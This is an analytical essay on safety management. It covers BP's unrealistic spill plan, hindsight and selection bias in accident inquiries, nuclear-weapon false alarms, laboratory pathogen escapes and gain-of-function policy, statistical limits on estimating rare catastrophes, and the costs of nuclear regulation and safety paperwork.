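Since late 2010, federal rules have required offshore operators to run a safety management system that also covers their contractors. This addresses the right problem, since somebody now has to look at all the barriers. Its effect is hard to measure because other things changed too. The government tightened the rules on blowout preventers in 2016, relaxed them in 2019 and tightened some of them again in 2023, while the amount of drilling rose and fell with the price of oil.

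### Plans nobody could carry out

After the explosion, oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. BP's government-approved spill plan was nearly 600 pages long. It covered protecting walruses, which do not live in the Gulf, and named a wildlife expert who had died in 2005.

The sociologist Lee Clarke had called such plans "fantasy documents" in *Mission Improbable* (1999). An organization writes one when it has to show that it can control a disaster for which it has little relevant experience. His examples include the US Post Office's arrangements for delivering mail after a nuclear war, which included change-of-address cards for survivors. Clarke did not think the planners were necessarily lying. The plan's real use was to persuade other people, and often the planners themselves, that somebody was in control, and it could do that even if it would not work in a disaster.

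BP claimed in its plan that its contractors could recover about 490,000 barrels of oil a day. The well released about 60,000 barrels a day at most, yet skimming boats collected only about 3 percent of the roughly 4.9 million barrels released. They recovered about 150,000 barrels in nearly three months, less than a third of what BP had claimed its contractors could recover in a single day.

Most of the gap came from the official method of calculation:

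daily capacity = pumping rate per hour × 24 × 0.2

A skimmer that can pump 1,000 barrels an hour counts as 4,800 barrels a day, even if there is no thick oil for it to pump. BP could reach an enormous total by listing enough skimmers. The regulator could check the sum without learning whether the skimmers would work on a thin, scattered slick in bad weather.

BP also had no equipment ready to seal a leaking well in such deep water, so engineers had to design and build it during the spill. Oil companies have since paid for sealing equipment that they keep ready on the Gulf coast. In 2012 the government made them show that they could use it by lowering a device onto a mock wellhead nearly 7,000 feet (2,100 metres) down. No exercise can reproduce a real blowout, but this one gave better evidence than any written plan could. Exercises are also a good test for fantasy documents, because an organization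 that cannot carry out its plan in good weather on a date it chose will not manage it in an emergency.

### What the organizations without accidents were doing

People who know how events turned out tend to think the outcome was predictable. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people read about an obscure nineteenth-century war. Those who had been told the result thought it had been more likely all along than the others did, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew.

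Inquiry panels also judge decisions in hindsight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate Challenger, compared launching with known faults to Russian roulette. The Columbia investigators replied that launching looks that way only in hindsight. They counted more than 4,000 parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and NASA had granted waivers for over 3,000 of them. A manager in 2002 who wanted to act on the most dangerous warning would have had to pick the foam out of that list.

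Selection bias is at least as serious a problem as hindsight. Knief, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, lists eleven traits of organizations that have catastrophes, such as discouraging dissent and putting output before safety. His table has a column each for Bhopal, Challenger, Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, and nearly every box is ticked. He says organizations with these traits have a high likelihood of catastrophe, but the table has no column for an organization that avoided one.

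Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 plants have a disaster, and investigators find that dissent was discouraged at 9 of those 10. To interpret this finding, we would need to know how often dissent was discouraged at the other 990 plants, which nobody has investigated.

| Share of the other 990 that also discourage dissent | Disaster rate where dissent is discouraged | Disaster rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
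| 90 percent | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| 10 percent | 8 percent | 0.1 percent |

In the first row, a plant with the trait is just as likely to have a disaster as one without it. In the second, it is about 74 times as likely, yet the investigators would write the same report in both cases.

Two of the American inquiries included something like a comparison group. Baker's panel visited all five of BP's American refineries and found serious weaknesses in process safety at every one, though only Texas City had exploded. In 2010, members of Congress obtained the spill plans of four other large oil companies and found them nearly identical to BP's. Three of the plans, like BP's, mentioned walruses. Both faults were therefore common among companies or plants that had not had a disaster. That is good reason to fix them everywhere, but an inspector who had found them beforehand could not have used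 them to predict which refinery or well would have the next disaster.

Accident inquiries are good at showing how a check can fail. An inquiry can establish without a control group that an adviser who has not read a report cannot find the errors in it, or that a gauge cannot measure liquid above its range. But inquiries cannot show how often such failures happen, or how much safer an organization would be without them.

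A ministry could check some of this at little cost. It could take the safety cases of the Nimrod and of several aircraft of similar age that never crashed, remove the names, and ask engineers who did not know the outcomes to grade them. If the other fleets had also left 40 percent of their hazards open, the poor safety case would be a weaker explanation of the crash than it seems. NASA could do the same with old reports of foam, O-rings and faults that never caused an accident. If engineers could not pick out the two fatal faults without knowing the outcomes, telling managers to listen to warnings would be of little use.

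## Near misses with nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens

Airlines became safe partly because investigators could study many crashes. Nobody can learn to prevent a nuclear war or a laboratory-made pandemic that way, because the first one might kill millions and leave few institutions able to apply the lesson. Researchers therefore study near misses, events that could have become catastrophes. These are harder to interpret than accidents, because a false alarm that ends safely can be credited to either luck or good defences.

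### Sagan's test

In *The limits of safety* (1993), Sagan used near misses with American nuclear weapons to test Perrow's theory against the Berkeley researchers' high reliability theory. He chose a case that should have favoured the Berkeley theory, so a failure there would be strong evidence against it. The American nuclear forces had plenty of money, strict discipline, many backups and every reason to avoid an accident, and outsiders thought their safety record was excellent. Sagan searched formerly classified archives to find out what had happened during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, before and after a bomber crash in Greenland in 1968, and during later false warnings of attack.

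An earlier incident helps explain the Greenland crash. On the night of 24 November 1961, Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and missiles, lost all its links to NORAD, the air defence command. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, this also cut SAC off from the three radar stations that would have warned it of a missile attack, including one at Thule in Greenland. Separate lines seemed unlikely to fail together by chance, so a Soviet attack seemed plausible, and bomber crews started their engines. SAC then reached a bomber flying near Thule by radio, and its crew confirmed that the base was still there. The supposedly separate lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

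SAC kept a bomber near Thule for years as a backup, so that it could tell a broken communications line from a destroyed base. On 21 January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire, probably because somebody had put foam cushions near a heating vent. The crew bailed out and the aircraft hit the sea ice about 11 kilometres from the base. The conventional explosives in its four hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

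Sagan asked what would have happened if the bomber had hit the base. SAC would have lost the radar, the lines and the bomber at the same moment, a combination it would have taken as a sign of attack. If one of the bombs had also produced a nuclear explosion, sensors at the base would have reported it. The flights SAC had added to prevent a mistaken war had created a new way for one to start. This is what Perrow meant when he warned that safety devices can interact with the system they protect. But a mistaken war would still have required a very unlucky crash, and officers could have checked the other radar stations before doing anything irreversible.

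### The same mistake, seventeen years apart

On 28 October 1962, the last day of the most dangerous phase of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to hit near Tampa, Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite appeared over the horizon, and they confused the two. NORAD learned that the report was false when the expected explosion did not occur.

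On 9 November 1979, test data again got into the live warning system when somebody loaded a training tape into a NORAD computer. Screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard. Within a few minutes, officers had checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

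NORAD then built a separate centre for running tests, which guarded against a repeat of the 1979 alarm but not against false alarms with other causes. In June 1980 a computer chip failed, and NORAD's computers again reported incoming missiles. NORAD constantly sent test messages to check that its lines worked, and these had the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Bomber crews started their engines again before officers decided that the warning made no sense. Engineers later removed the missile numbers from the test messages.

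Sagan thought that secrecy and loyalty made this kind of learning slow. During the Cuban crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rushed the first Minuteman missiles into service and, in serious violation of the safety rules, rigged the equipment so they could launch them on their own. When investigators came after the crisis, people at the base altered the evidence to hide this from higher command. The truth would have damaged their unit and their careers. Classification also kept most people outside the military from noticing when the same problem recurred. Commercial pilots, by contrast, can report their own mistakes to NASA with much less risk of punishment, and other airlines can learn from the reports.

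### The reply that the safeguards worked

None of these events led to a war or an accidental nuclear explosion. In 1979 the officers checked the computer's warning against the sensors before trusting it, as the system's designers intended. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* describes bombs that came close to exploding, but adds that at least some of the safety systems worked each time.

Some accidents came much closer to a nuclear explosion than others. In January 1961, a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One of them went through most of the steps needed to explode. An engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' safety devices, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The switch worked, but no designer would choose to rely on one switch to keep a bomb from exploding in a crash.

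The military also improved safety. The day after the Thule crash, SAC stopped keeping armed bombers in the air, and in 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off ground alert as well. Designers added coded locks, explosives that are harder to set off by accident, and parts that disable the bomb when a fire heats them. In 1968 the Pentagon required new weapons to have less than a 1 in a million chance of a nuclear explosion if they were in an accident.

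The accident record can't confirm that figure. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, and none caused a nuclear explosion. By the 3/n rule, this rules out only a chance of nuclear explosion above about 9 percent per accident. Some of the bombs also had no nuclear core installed, so the record is weaker evidence than the count of 32 suggests.

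Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes Sagan's conclusion that the military organizations did worse than the public knew but better than anyone should reasonably have expected. Sagan blamed the task itself, which required weapons to be always ready to launch but never go off by mistake. In a later review, *On the Brink*, he argued that no reasonable nuclear policy needs more than a thousand weapons ready for immediate launch. Taking weapons off alert would loosen the coupling and give people more time to recognize a false alarm. Some strategists reply that in a crisis each side might race to put its weapons back on alert, which could be more dangerous than leaving them on alert.

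Overall, Sagan's evidence seems to favour Perrow on how backups behave and how organizations hide mistakes. It doesn't settle how likely a catastrophe was, because Sagan showed that several bad combinations were possible but couldn't say how often they would occur.

### Infections and escapes from laboratories

Pathogen researchers have had actual accidents, though most have been small. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, searched journals, accident databases and online reports. They found 309 people who had caught an infection in a laboratory, eight of whom died. One type of salmonella caused half of the infections, mostly in a single outbreak that included students in teaching laboratories. Procedural errors caused 69 percent of the infections.

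They also counted 16 escapes, but these varied widely, and in some the pathogen never left the building.

| Escape | Reported cause | Known human cases |
|---|---|---|
| SARS virus, Singapore, 2003 | Procedural error | 1 |
| SARS virus, Beijing, 2004 | Procedural error | 11 |
| Old smallpox vials in a cold room, Maryland, 2014 | Procedural error | 0 |
| Live anthrax shipped by a US Army site, Utah, 2015 | Procedural error | 0 |
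| *Brucella* bacteria, Lanzhou, China, 2019 | Procedural error | 10,528 |

The Lanzhou leak had by far the most victims. A vaccine factory had used expired disinfectant, and bacteria that cause brucellosis escaped in its waste gas. The disease can cause months of fever and pain, but it hardly ever spreads between people, so the outbreak could not grow into a pandemic.

The Beijing escape came closer to catastrophe, even though far fewer people fell ill. SARS spreads between people, and it had killed roughly a tenth of those known to have caught it in the 2002–2003 epidemic. Blacksell and colleagues list 747 people exposed after the Beijing escape. Chinese health officials stopped the outbreak by tracing and isolating contacts, which worked because people with SARS mostly infect others after they become visibly ill. A virus that spreads before symptoms appear would have been much harder to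 stop.

The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates American laboratories that work with especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, has better figures for a smaller group. At the end of 2024 it had 230 registered organizations and 8,902 people approved for access. That year it received 273 reports of releases, which include any accident that exposes a worker. Of these, 231 involved exposure, and laboratories gave medical monitoring or treatment to 945 people. Nobody became ill. There were also nine reported losses, most of them due to faulty records, and no thefts.

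The programme reports that no worker in a regulated laboratory has died from work with these agents since it began in 2003. Blacksell and colleagues list two fatal plague infections in the United States. Both can be right, because the programme exempts strains that scientists have weakened, so its record excludes deaths from them. In 2009, a researcher in Chicago died from an exempt strain of plague. The strain was harmless to most people because it could not get enough iron from the body, but he had an undiagnosed condition that overloaded his body with iron.

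### From a drain to a farm

Investigators often can't trace how a pathogen escaped, but in Britain they reconstructed a likely route from the Pirbright laboratory site. In August 2007, cattle on a farm in Surrey caught foot-and-mouth disease, which does little harm to people but can badly damage a country's livestock trade. The Health and Safety Executive reported that the virus was a laboratory strain not found in nature. All three organizations at the nearby Pirbright site were working with it: the government-funded Institute for Animal Health and two companies, Merial and Stabilitech.

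Waste water from the laboratories went through a shared drain to a final chemical treatment plant, so the drain was a barrier between live virus and the countryside. The Health and Safety Executive found cracked pipes, tree roots growing through them and unsealed manholes. It judged that contaminated water had probably leaked into the soil, and that heavy rain in July may have contributed. Builders were digging around the drain at the time, and the site didn't properly control their vehicles.

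According to Personnel Today, there was no evidence that Merial had a permit system for digging around its discharge pipe, although the drain probably contained live virus. Vehicles then carried contaminated soil along a lane past the farm. Investigators thought the virus probably reached the farm this way, although they could not prove each step.

The BBC reported that people at the site had worried about the pipe for years but nobody had repaired it, possibly for lack of money. No company had an urgent reason to fix a shared drain. This resembles the drift that Jens Rasmussen described.

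On 22 November 2007, a faulty valve at Merial again let the virus into the drains. The Independent reported that this time the drainage and treatment system contained it.

### Why nobody knows the rate

To estimate the risk of such accidents, researchers would need to divide the number of accidents by the amount of work done. Nobody has a worldwide count of how many laboratories handle each pathogen, how many people work in them or how many experiments they do. The United States keeps a register, but 190 of the 273 releases in 2024 came from laboratories outside it, often hospitals or clinics that discovered a dangerous microbe in a patient's sample. Registered organizations treated or monitored 69 people, about 8 for every 1,000 with approved access. Unregistered laboratories treated or monitored 876, but researchers can't calculate a rate for them because there is no count of their staff.

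The accident count is uncertain too. A worker who catches a common infection may never learn that it came from the laboratory, and institutions may not publish an embarrassing accident. In Blacksell's review, 77 percent of infections were in the United States, which probably reflects fuller reporting there more than greater carelessness. Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, later found 712 human cases between 2000 and 2024, more than twice as many as Blacksell's review. The three extra years are unlikely to explain all of that difference.

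It is not known whether a laboratory has ever caused a pandemic. An influenza virus that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from about 1950, so many scientists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Scientists and governments still disagree about how Covid-19 began. If neither pandemic came from a laboratory or vaccine trial, the record of the last 50 years is consistent with a yearly risk of anything up to about 6 percent. If both did, the simplest estimate is two in 50 years, or 4 percent a year.

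### What the United States now bans

In May 2025 President Trump ordered American agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which broadly means experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful, and to write a new policy. The resulting *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, replaced a 2024 policy that relied mainly on lists of pathogens.

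According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, an experiment now counts as dangerous if it could do significant harm to society and it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving a listed outcome, such as making a microbe spread more easily. The government won't fund such experiments. Institutions must check all their life-science research against the definition and send possible cases to an independent federal body. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

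The new test can cover any microbe, including those a list of pathogens would miss, but it is harder to check than a list because institutions have to judge what counts as a substantial risk. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight but thinks the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. The biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall thinks it is meant to scare scientists away from infectious-disease research in general. Forty projects that agencies paused in 2025 remain paused, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

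Agencies had 120 days to publish detailed guidance. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported that the policy would take effect in mid-November 2026. The policy does not yet cover all privately funded work. Jones Day (2026) notes that, according to the policy, stopping all such research would require a new law.

As far as the published accounts show, none of the 16 escapes Blacksell reports involved a pathogen that scientists had deliberately made more dangerous. The ban would therefore have prevented few or none of them. The best argument for the ban is that it might prevent an escape far worse than any so far, but this argument cannot be tested against the record of past escapes.

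A separate draft from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, covers ordinary accidents. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending its biosafety rules from genetically engineered material to all biohazards. The draft would require institutions to report every possible laboratory infection and every incident in the two highest levels of containment. This would give a better accident count for the institutions that NIH supports. To calculate a rate, NIH would also have to ask them how many people do the work and for how many hours.

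### What survival can prove

The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have both had nuclear weapons since 1949 and have not fought a nuclear war. By the 3/n rule, those 77 years are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a yearly risk of up to 3/77, or about 4 percent, which would mean roughly an 86 percent chance of a nuclear war in the next 50 years. They are also compatible with a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. Showing that the yearly risk was below 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 years without a nuclear war, and the weapons, computers and governments would all have changed long before then.

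It is tempting to think that counting near misses solves this problem. Suppose there have been m near misses in n years, and each had a chance q of becoming a catastrophe. Then

yearly risk = (m ÷ n) × q

None of the m near misses became a catastrophe, so the 3/n rule puts q, the chance that a near miss becomes one, at no more than about 3/m. Multiplying this by the yearly rate of near misses, m/n, gives an upper limit on the yearly risk of 3/n, which is the limit already given by n years without a catastrophe. With 20 near misses, each could have had up to a 15 percent chance of ending in war, and with 100, up to 3 percent, but the upper limit on the yearly risk is 4 percent in both cases. The number of near misses alone therefore doesn't change the limit, and researchers have to find out how close each one came.

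Survival is also unreliable evidence that the risk was low, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. Historians would therefore always see a history without one, however dangerous the world had been. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the anthropic shadow in 2010.

Suppose we initially think the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 5 percent. A world with the lower risk would have a 93 percent chance of surviving 77 years, and one with the higher risk only a 2 percent chance. By ordinary reasoning, our survival therefore lowers the probability that we live in the higher-risk world from 50 percent to about 2 percent. But some philosophers argue that survival should leave the odds at 50–50 if observers could only find themselves in a surviving world.

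Others reject this reasoning. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that every marksman has missed. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. Leslie's argument is persuasive, and the anthropic shadow is also weaker for disasters that leave survivors. People in New Zealand, for example, would probably have survived a nuclear war in 1979 and been able to write about it. The effect matters most for the worst events, such as a pathogen that killed everybody.

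### A weak system or one that works?

Many near misses can be a sign that barriers are working or that they are failing. Two laboratories might each make 100 mistakes in a year and have three barriers, the first of which stops 90. In one laboratory the second barrier stops 9 of the remaining 10, while in the other it stops only 2. The third barrier stops the rest, so neither laboratory has an escape. But the second laboratory is much more dangerous, because 8 mistakes reached its last barrier, and whatever got them past the second may also get them past the third. Both laboratories made the same number of mistakes, so the difference shows only if someone records how many barriers each mistake passed.

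By this test, the select-agent figures are fairly reassuring. Laboratories detected 231 exposures and offered treatment where it was needed, and no one became ill. The old drain at Pirbright and the bomb at Goldsboro look much worse because so little protection remained when the earlier barriers failed.

It also matters whether a planned safeguard stopped the accident. Late on 25 October 1962, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm had been wired wrongly and sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed that a war had started. An officer learned of the mistake in time, drove onto the runway and flashed his headlights until the planes stopped.

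## What safety management costs

A safety barrier costs money whether or not it ever prevents an accident. Robert Kates's figures for 1979 imply that Americans spent between 3.5 and 6 percent of national income on managing technological hazards. To judge whether such spending is worthwhile, it helps to consider separately the money spent on equipment, the money spent on staff and paperwork, the delays that regulation causes, and the benefits that people go without.

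Equipment is the easiest to price. Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, reports that the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months on one project by arguing for less elaborate earthquake protection. (John Fingleton is an economist who led a taskforce on nuclear rules for the British government.)

Staff and paperwork can cost as much as hardware. Britain's offshore safety case rules had cost more than £1 billion by 1995. The environmental assessment for Sizewell C, a nuclear plant under construction in Suffolk, ran to 44,260 pages, whereas a 1988 review found that four out of five such assessments had fewer than 100 pages.

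Delay is expensive mainly because builders borrow. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a power plant in equal yearly amounts and pays 7 percent interest. If it finishes in five years, the plant costs $11.5 billion with interest. If it takes ten years, the plant costs $13.8 billion for the same steel and concrete. There are few measurements of how much delay safety rules alone cause, because most late projects are late for several reasons.

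A delayed plant also generates no electricity until it opens. Each of the two reactors at Hinkley Point C in Somerset should generate about 12 terawatt-hours a year. Fingleton calculates that this could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions from gas, and points out that safety regulators can't take this into account in individual decisions.

### Why American reactors became expensive

American nuclear plants became more expensive as companies built more of them, although forecasters usually expect a reactor design to get cheaper with repetition. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) studied 107 plants in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*. They found that each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, the cost per unit of capacity rose to about 2.15 times its earlier level. In three of the four most common designs, the first plant was the cheapest.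 These are "overnight" costs, which exclude interest.

For one standard design, the researchers broke the cost into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 percent of the increase. The government database behind these figures attributes the increase to rapid growth in safety rules and to the rework, inflexible quality checks and low morale that followed. That explanation is plausible, but it is the compilers' opinion, and they didn't measure these effects.

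Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, to find out why costs rose. Its design stayed the same from 1976 to 1987, but workers installed steel 40 percent more slowly and concrete 50 percent more slowly. Their pace fell most sharply just after Three Mile Island. Between 1987 and 2017, costs rose mainly because of a new design, Westinghouse's AP1000, which can cool itself without pumps. It needs a separate steel shell, five times as thick as the old steel liner.

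The researchers attributed about 30 percent of the building's cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to interruptions by inspectors and other safety staff, about 40 percent to other declines in workers' performance, and about 30 percent to research and design.

The first figure covers only the direct cost of one building, which made up just 3 to 4 percent of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987, so it doesn't measure regulation's share of the cost of nuclear power. It also leaves out some of the cost of safety, because the researchers classified the thicker shell and some of the slowdown from extra documentation as design. Some of what builders paid for, such as the AP1000's cooling system, was worth having.

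Much of the waste had little to do with safety. Interviews at nuclear sites showed that craft workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours. Missing materials and tools accounted for 27 percent of the lost time, or about one working day a week. At two recent American projects, workers placed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than the rate in industry guidelines.

### Do costs rise everywhere?

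If American regulators were the main cause of the increase in reactor construction costs, countries with steadier rules should have avoided it. Arnulf Grubler, an energy researcher, tested this on France, where one state utility built nearly all the reactors to a few standard designs. In 2010 he reported that real construction costs had risen substantially there too. Figures that the French state auditor published in 2012 showed a smaller rise.

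In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. Cost trends varied widely between countries, and in South Korea costs fell. The researchers concluded that rising costs are not inherent in nuclear power.

Grubler, Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman objected to their use of overnight costs, which are $10 billion for both the five-year and ten-year plants in the earlier example. They also objected to the inclusion of early demonstration reactors and of South Korean figures that no independent body had audited. Eash-Gates and colleagues also say that independently verified costs for China, Japan and South Korea are largely missing.

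The objections weaken the South Korean success story, but they don't show that costs must always rise. All these countries inspect their reactors, yet their construction costs have differed greatly, so the existence of regulation can't explain much of the difference by itself. Earlier work cited by Eash-Gates and colleagues found that French costs fell when the same firm built the same reactor model repeatedly. It is difficult for builders to learn from repetition in this way when a regulator keeps changing the rules.

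### Britain's ratchet

Fingleton's taskforce concluded that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, and that regulation was a central cause. It blamed government and industry as well as regulators. Its best argument is that the ALARP test, which requires owners to keep reducing risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, has become a ratchet.

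Inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) have a benchmark below which they normally stop pressing for further reductions in risk. For a member of the public, the benchmark starts from a yearly risk of death of one in a million. ONR assumes the usual 5 percent risk of fatal cancer per sievert, so

0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year

The average person in Britain receives 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from nature and medicine. In 2006 the regulator lowered its dose benchmarks because average doses in the industry had fallen, though its estimates of the risk had hardly changed. A plant that keeps doses lower than required can therefore lead to stricter standards for later plants.

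During the British review of one Japanese-American reactor design, the developer added expensive air filters that cut exposure by a ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If this refers to the public limit of 1 millisievert a year, a passenger on one transatlantic flight receives about 800 times as much radiation as the filters would spare a person in a year.

Companies often impose such costs on themselves. One told the taskforce that it had rejected factory-built modules partly because the regulator would not have liked them, although the regulator said that nobody had asked. The modules could have saved substantial time and money.

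Fingleton wants the government to decide how much risk is tolerable and to replace "gross disproportion" with ordinary proportionality. He says that in nuclear practice, when the risk is near the upper limit, a company may refuse a safety measure only if it costs ten times the benefit, but that this factor falls to one at the lower benchmark. His proposal would presumably reduce the factor of ten. The UK government accepted all 47 of his recommendations in principle. According to ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026), site operators have promised simpler safety cases, and new methods should be in full use by mid-2027.

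The taskforce's recommendations are more confident than the evidence for them warrants. *Further comments from non-government organisation members of the ONR-NGO Forum* (2025) criticises the taskforce's interim report for making assertions without presenting evidence. The final report gives more cases but leaves the supporting evidence out of its main text, partly so that people could speak openly. Readers therefore can't easily check whether the cases are typical.

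EDF, the French company building the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant, is spending £700 million on equipment to keep fish out of the cooling system or return them to the sea. Its modelling, which covers only five species, suggests that the equipment will save one salmon every 12 years and up to 528 twaite shad a year. EDF has a reason to underestimate these benefits because it has to pay for the equipment. The spending meets an environmental rule, so it is weak evidence about whether Britain spends too much on preventing meltdowns.

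In Adelard's *Nuclear regulations in transition*, an engineer who works on the safety of reactor control systems thought the review's interim report made some valid points. The lawyers at 39 Essex Chambers, in *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), were more worried about how the changes might affect the regulator's independence.

### Washington's deadlines

The American reforms go further. President Trump's executive order of 23 May 2025 gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) 18 months to rewrite its regulations. It also limited the NRC to 18 months for deciding on a new reactor and 12 months for deciding whether an existing one can keep running. POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) reports that the order's goal is to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050.

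The order also told the commission to stop assuming that radiation does harm in proportion to the dose, however small. If small doses are harmless, many present precautions are pointless, but if they aren't, looser limits will cause some deaths that nobody can trace to radiation. The international body that advises on radiation protection accepts that the risk at low doses is uncertain, but still thinks the assumption is the best available guide for setting rules.

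Several rules followed in 2026:

- In March the NRC finished a new licensing framework that suits designs other than the usual water-cooled reactors. Congress had ordered it in 2019, and the commission was about 21 months early.
- In October it allowed companies to reuse test data from reactors built for the Department of Energy or the military.
- In November it set strict deadlines for hearings in which people contest a licence. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that it dropped a plan to restrict representation by people who aren't lawyers.
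- Later that month it narrowed the work of its independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The committee would lose its regular reviews of licence renewals and of the NRC's safety research. This rule is due to take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives serious objections.

The data rule drew nearly 140 comments, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department, feared it would bypass independent civilian review. Some of the military data might be secret, and military reactors may follow different risk standards. The NRC replied that applicants must still meet every existing requirement and that its staff would judge each design independently.

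Keeping that promise depends on having staff who can do the work. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people and that interns and fellows would replace them. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more posts. If the NRC decides on a licence within 18 months, the speed alone won't show whether it has stopped asking pointless questions or difficult ones.

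Faster licensing would also remove only part of the delay. The NRC took nearly four years to license the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and the builders then finished them about seven years late. Licensing deadlines wouldn't solve problems on the building site, such as missing tools, though more stable rules might reduce rework.

### Safety clutter

Firms also create work that regulators don't require. In 2018 Drew Rae and colleagues used the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents and roles that people maintain in the name of safety but that don't make the actual work safer. Sometimes two forms record the same check. A firm may also apply a rule for field crews to office staff, or write so much detail into a simple precaution that it becomes a burden.

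Clutter accumulates because adding a rule is easier than removing one. A manager who adds a checklist after an accident has visibly done something, but gets little credit for removing one and a lot of blame if an accident follows.

For *Safety clutter*, Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues ran three focus groups with construction safety specialists in 2026 and observed work at 11 building sites. They distinguish effort that is worthless however people do it from effort that would be useful if a firm didn't make it excessive, irrelevant or hard to use. A firm should drop the first kind and repair the second.

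Clutter can draw attention away from serious hazards. A supervisor who spends the morning on duplicate forms has less time to check whether a trench is properly supported. A complete file may also persuade people that somebody has controlled the danger, as the Nimrod safety case did. Workers who fill in many useless forms may stop taking the useful ones seriously.

Raheemy and colleagues admit that nobody has yet shown that clutter causes more deaths or serious injuries. In Queensland, researchers at Griffith University worked with a water utility's construction crews. The Australian Water Association's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering* reports that the paperwork had little to do with keeping workers safe and that removing it raised productivity. But this is an industry body's account, and the crews did routine jobs they knew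 well, so they needed good written instructions much less than an operator at Three Mile Island would have.

### The price of a third barrier

Even without waste, each extra safeguard tends to achieve less than the last. Suppose a hazard would kill 100 people a year, and each barrier costs £10 million a year and stops 90 percent of whatever reaches it.

| Barrier | Deaths averted each year | Cost per death averted |
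|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | £111,000 |
| Second | 9 | £1.1 million |
| Third | 0.9 | £11.1 million |

The three barriers together cost only about £300,000 per death averted, but the third alone costs £11.1 million per death averted. A company defending its safety budget can correctly quote the first figure, and a critic can correctly quote the second. If averting a death is valued at £2 million, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify only two barriers. Under ALARP, a regulator who uses a disproportion factor of ten would also require the third, while one who uses a factor of one would not. If the third barrier shares a weakness with the others and stops only half of what reaches it, its cost rises to £20 million per death averted.

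The archaeologist Joseph Tainter made a similar argument about whole civilizations in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). Societies solve problems by adding officials, specialists and rules, all of which need resources. People first try the solutions that need few resources and work well, so later ones need more and achieve less. Eventually a society uses so much to maintain what it has that it can't absorb a new shock, and a simpler way of life starts to look attractive. Rome's early conquests paid for themselves with plunder, but later emperors had to use taxes to defend a huge frontier and put less and less silver in their coins.

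Safety regimes fit the first half of this argument quite well. By Arnold Barnett's figures, the improvement in air safety between 1968–1977 and the following decade saved about 1.5 lives per million boardings, while the improvement between 2008–2017 and 2018–2022 saved about 0.05. But airlines now carry roughly eight times as many people as in the late 1970s, so the later improvement still saves more than a quarter as many lives each year as the earlier one did. Nobody has separated the cost of each improvement from the cost of better aircraft, so these figures can't show whether returns on the spending have fallen.

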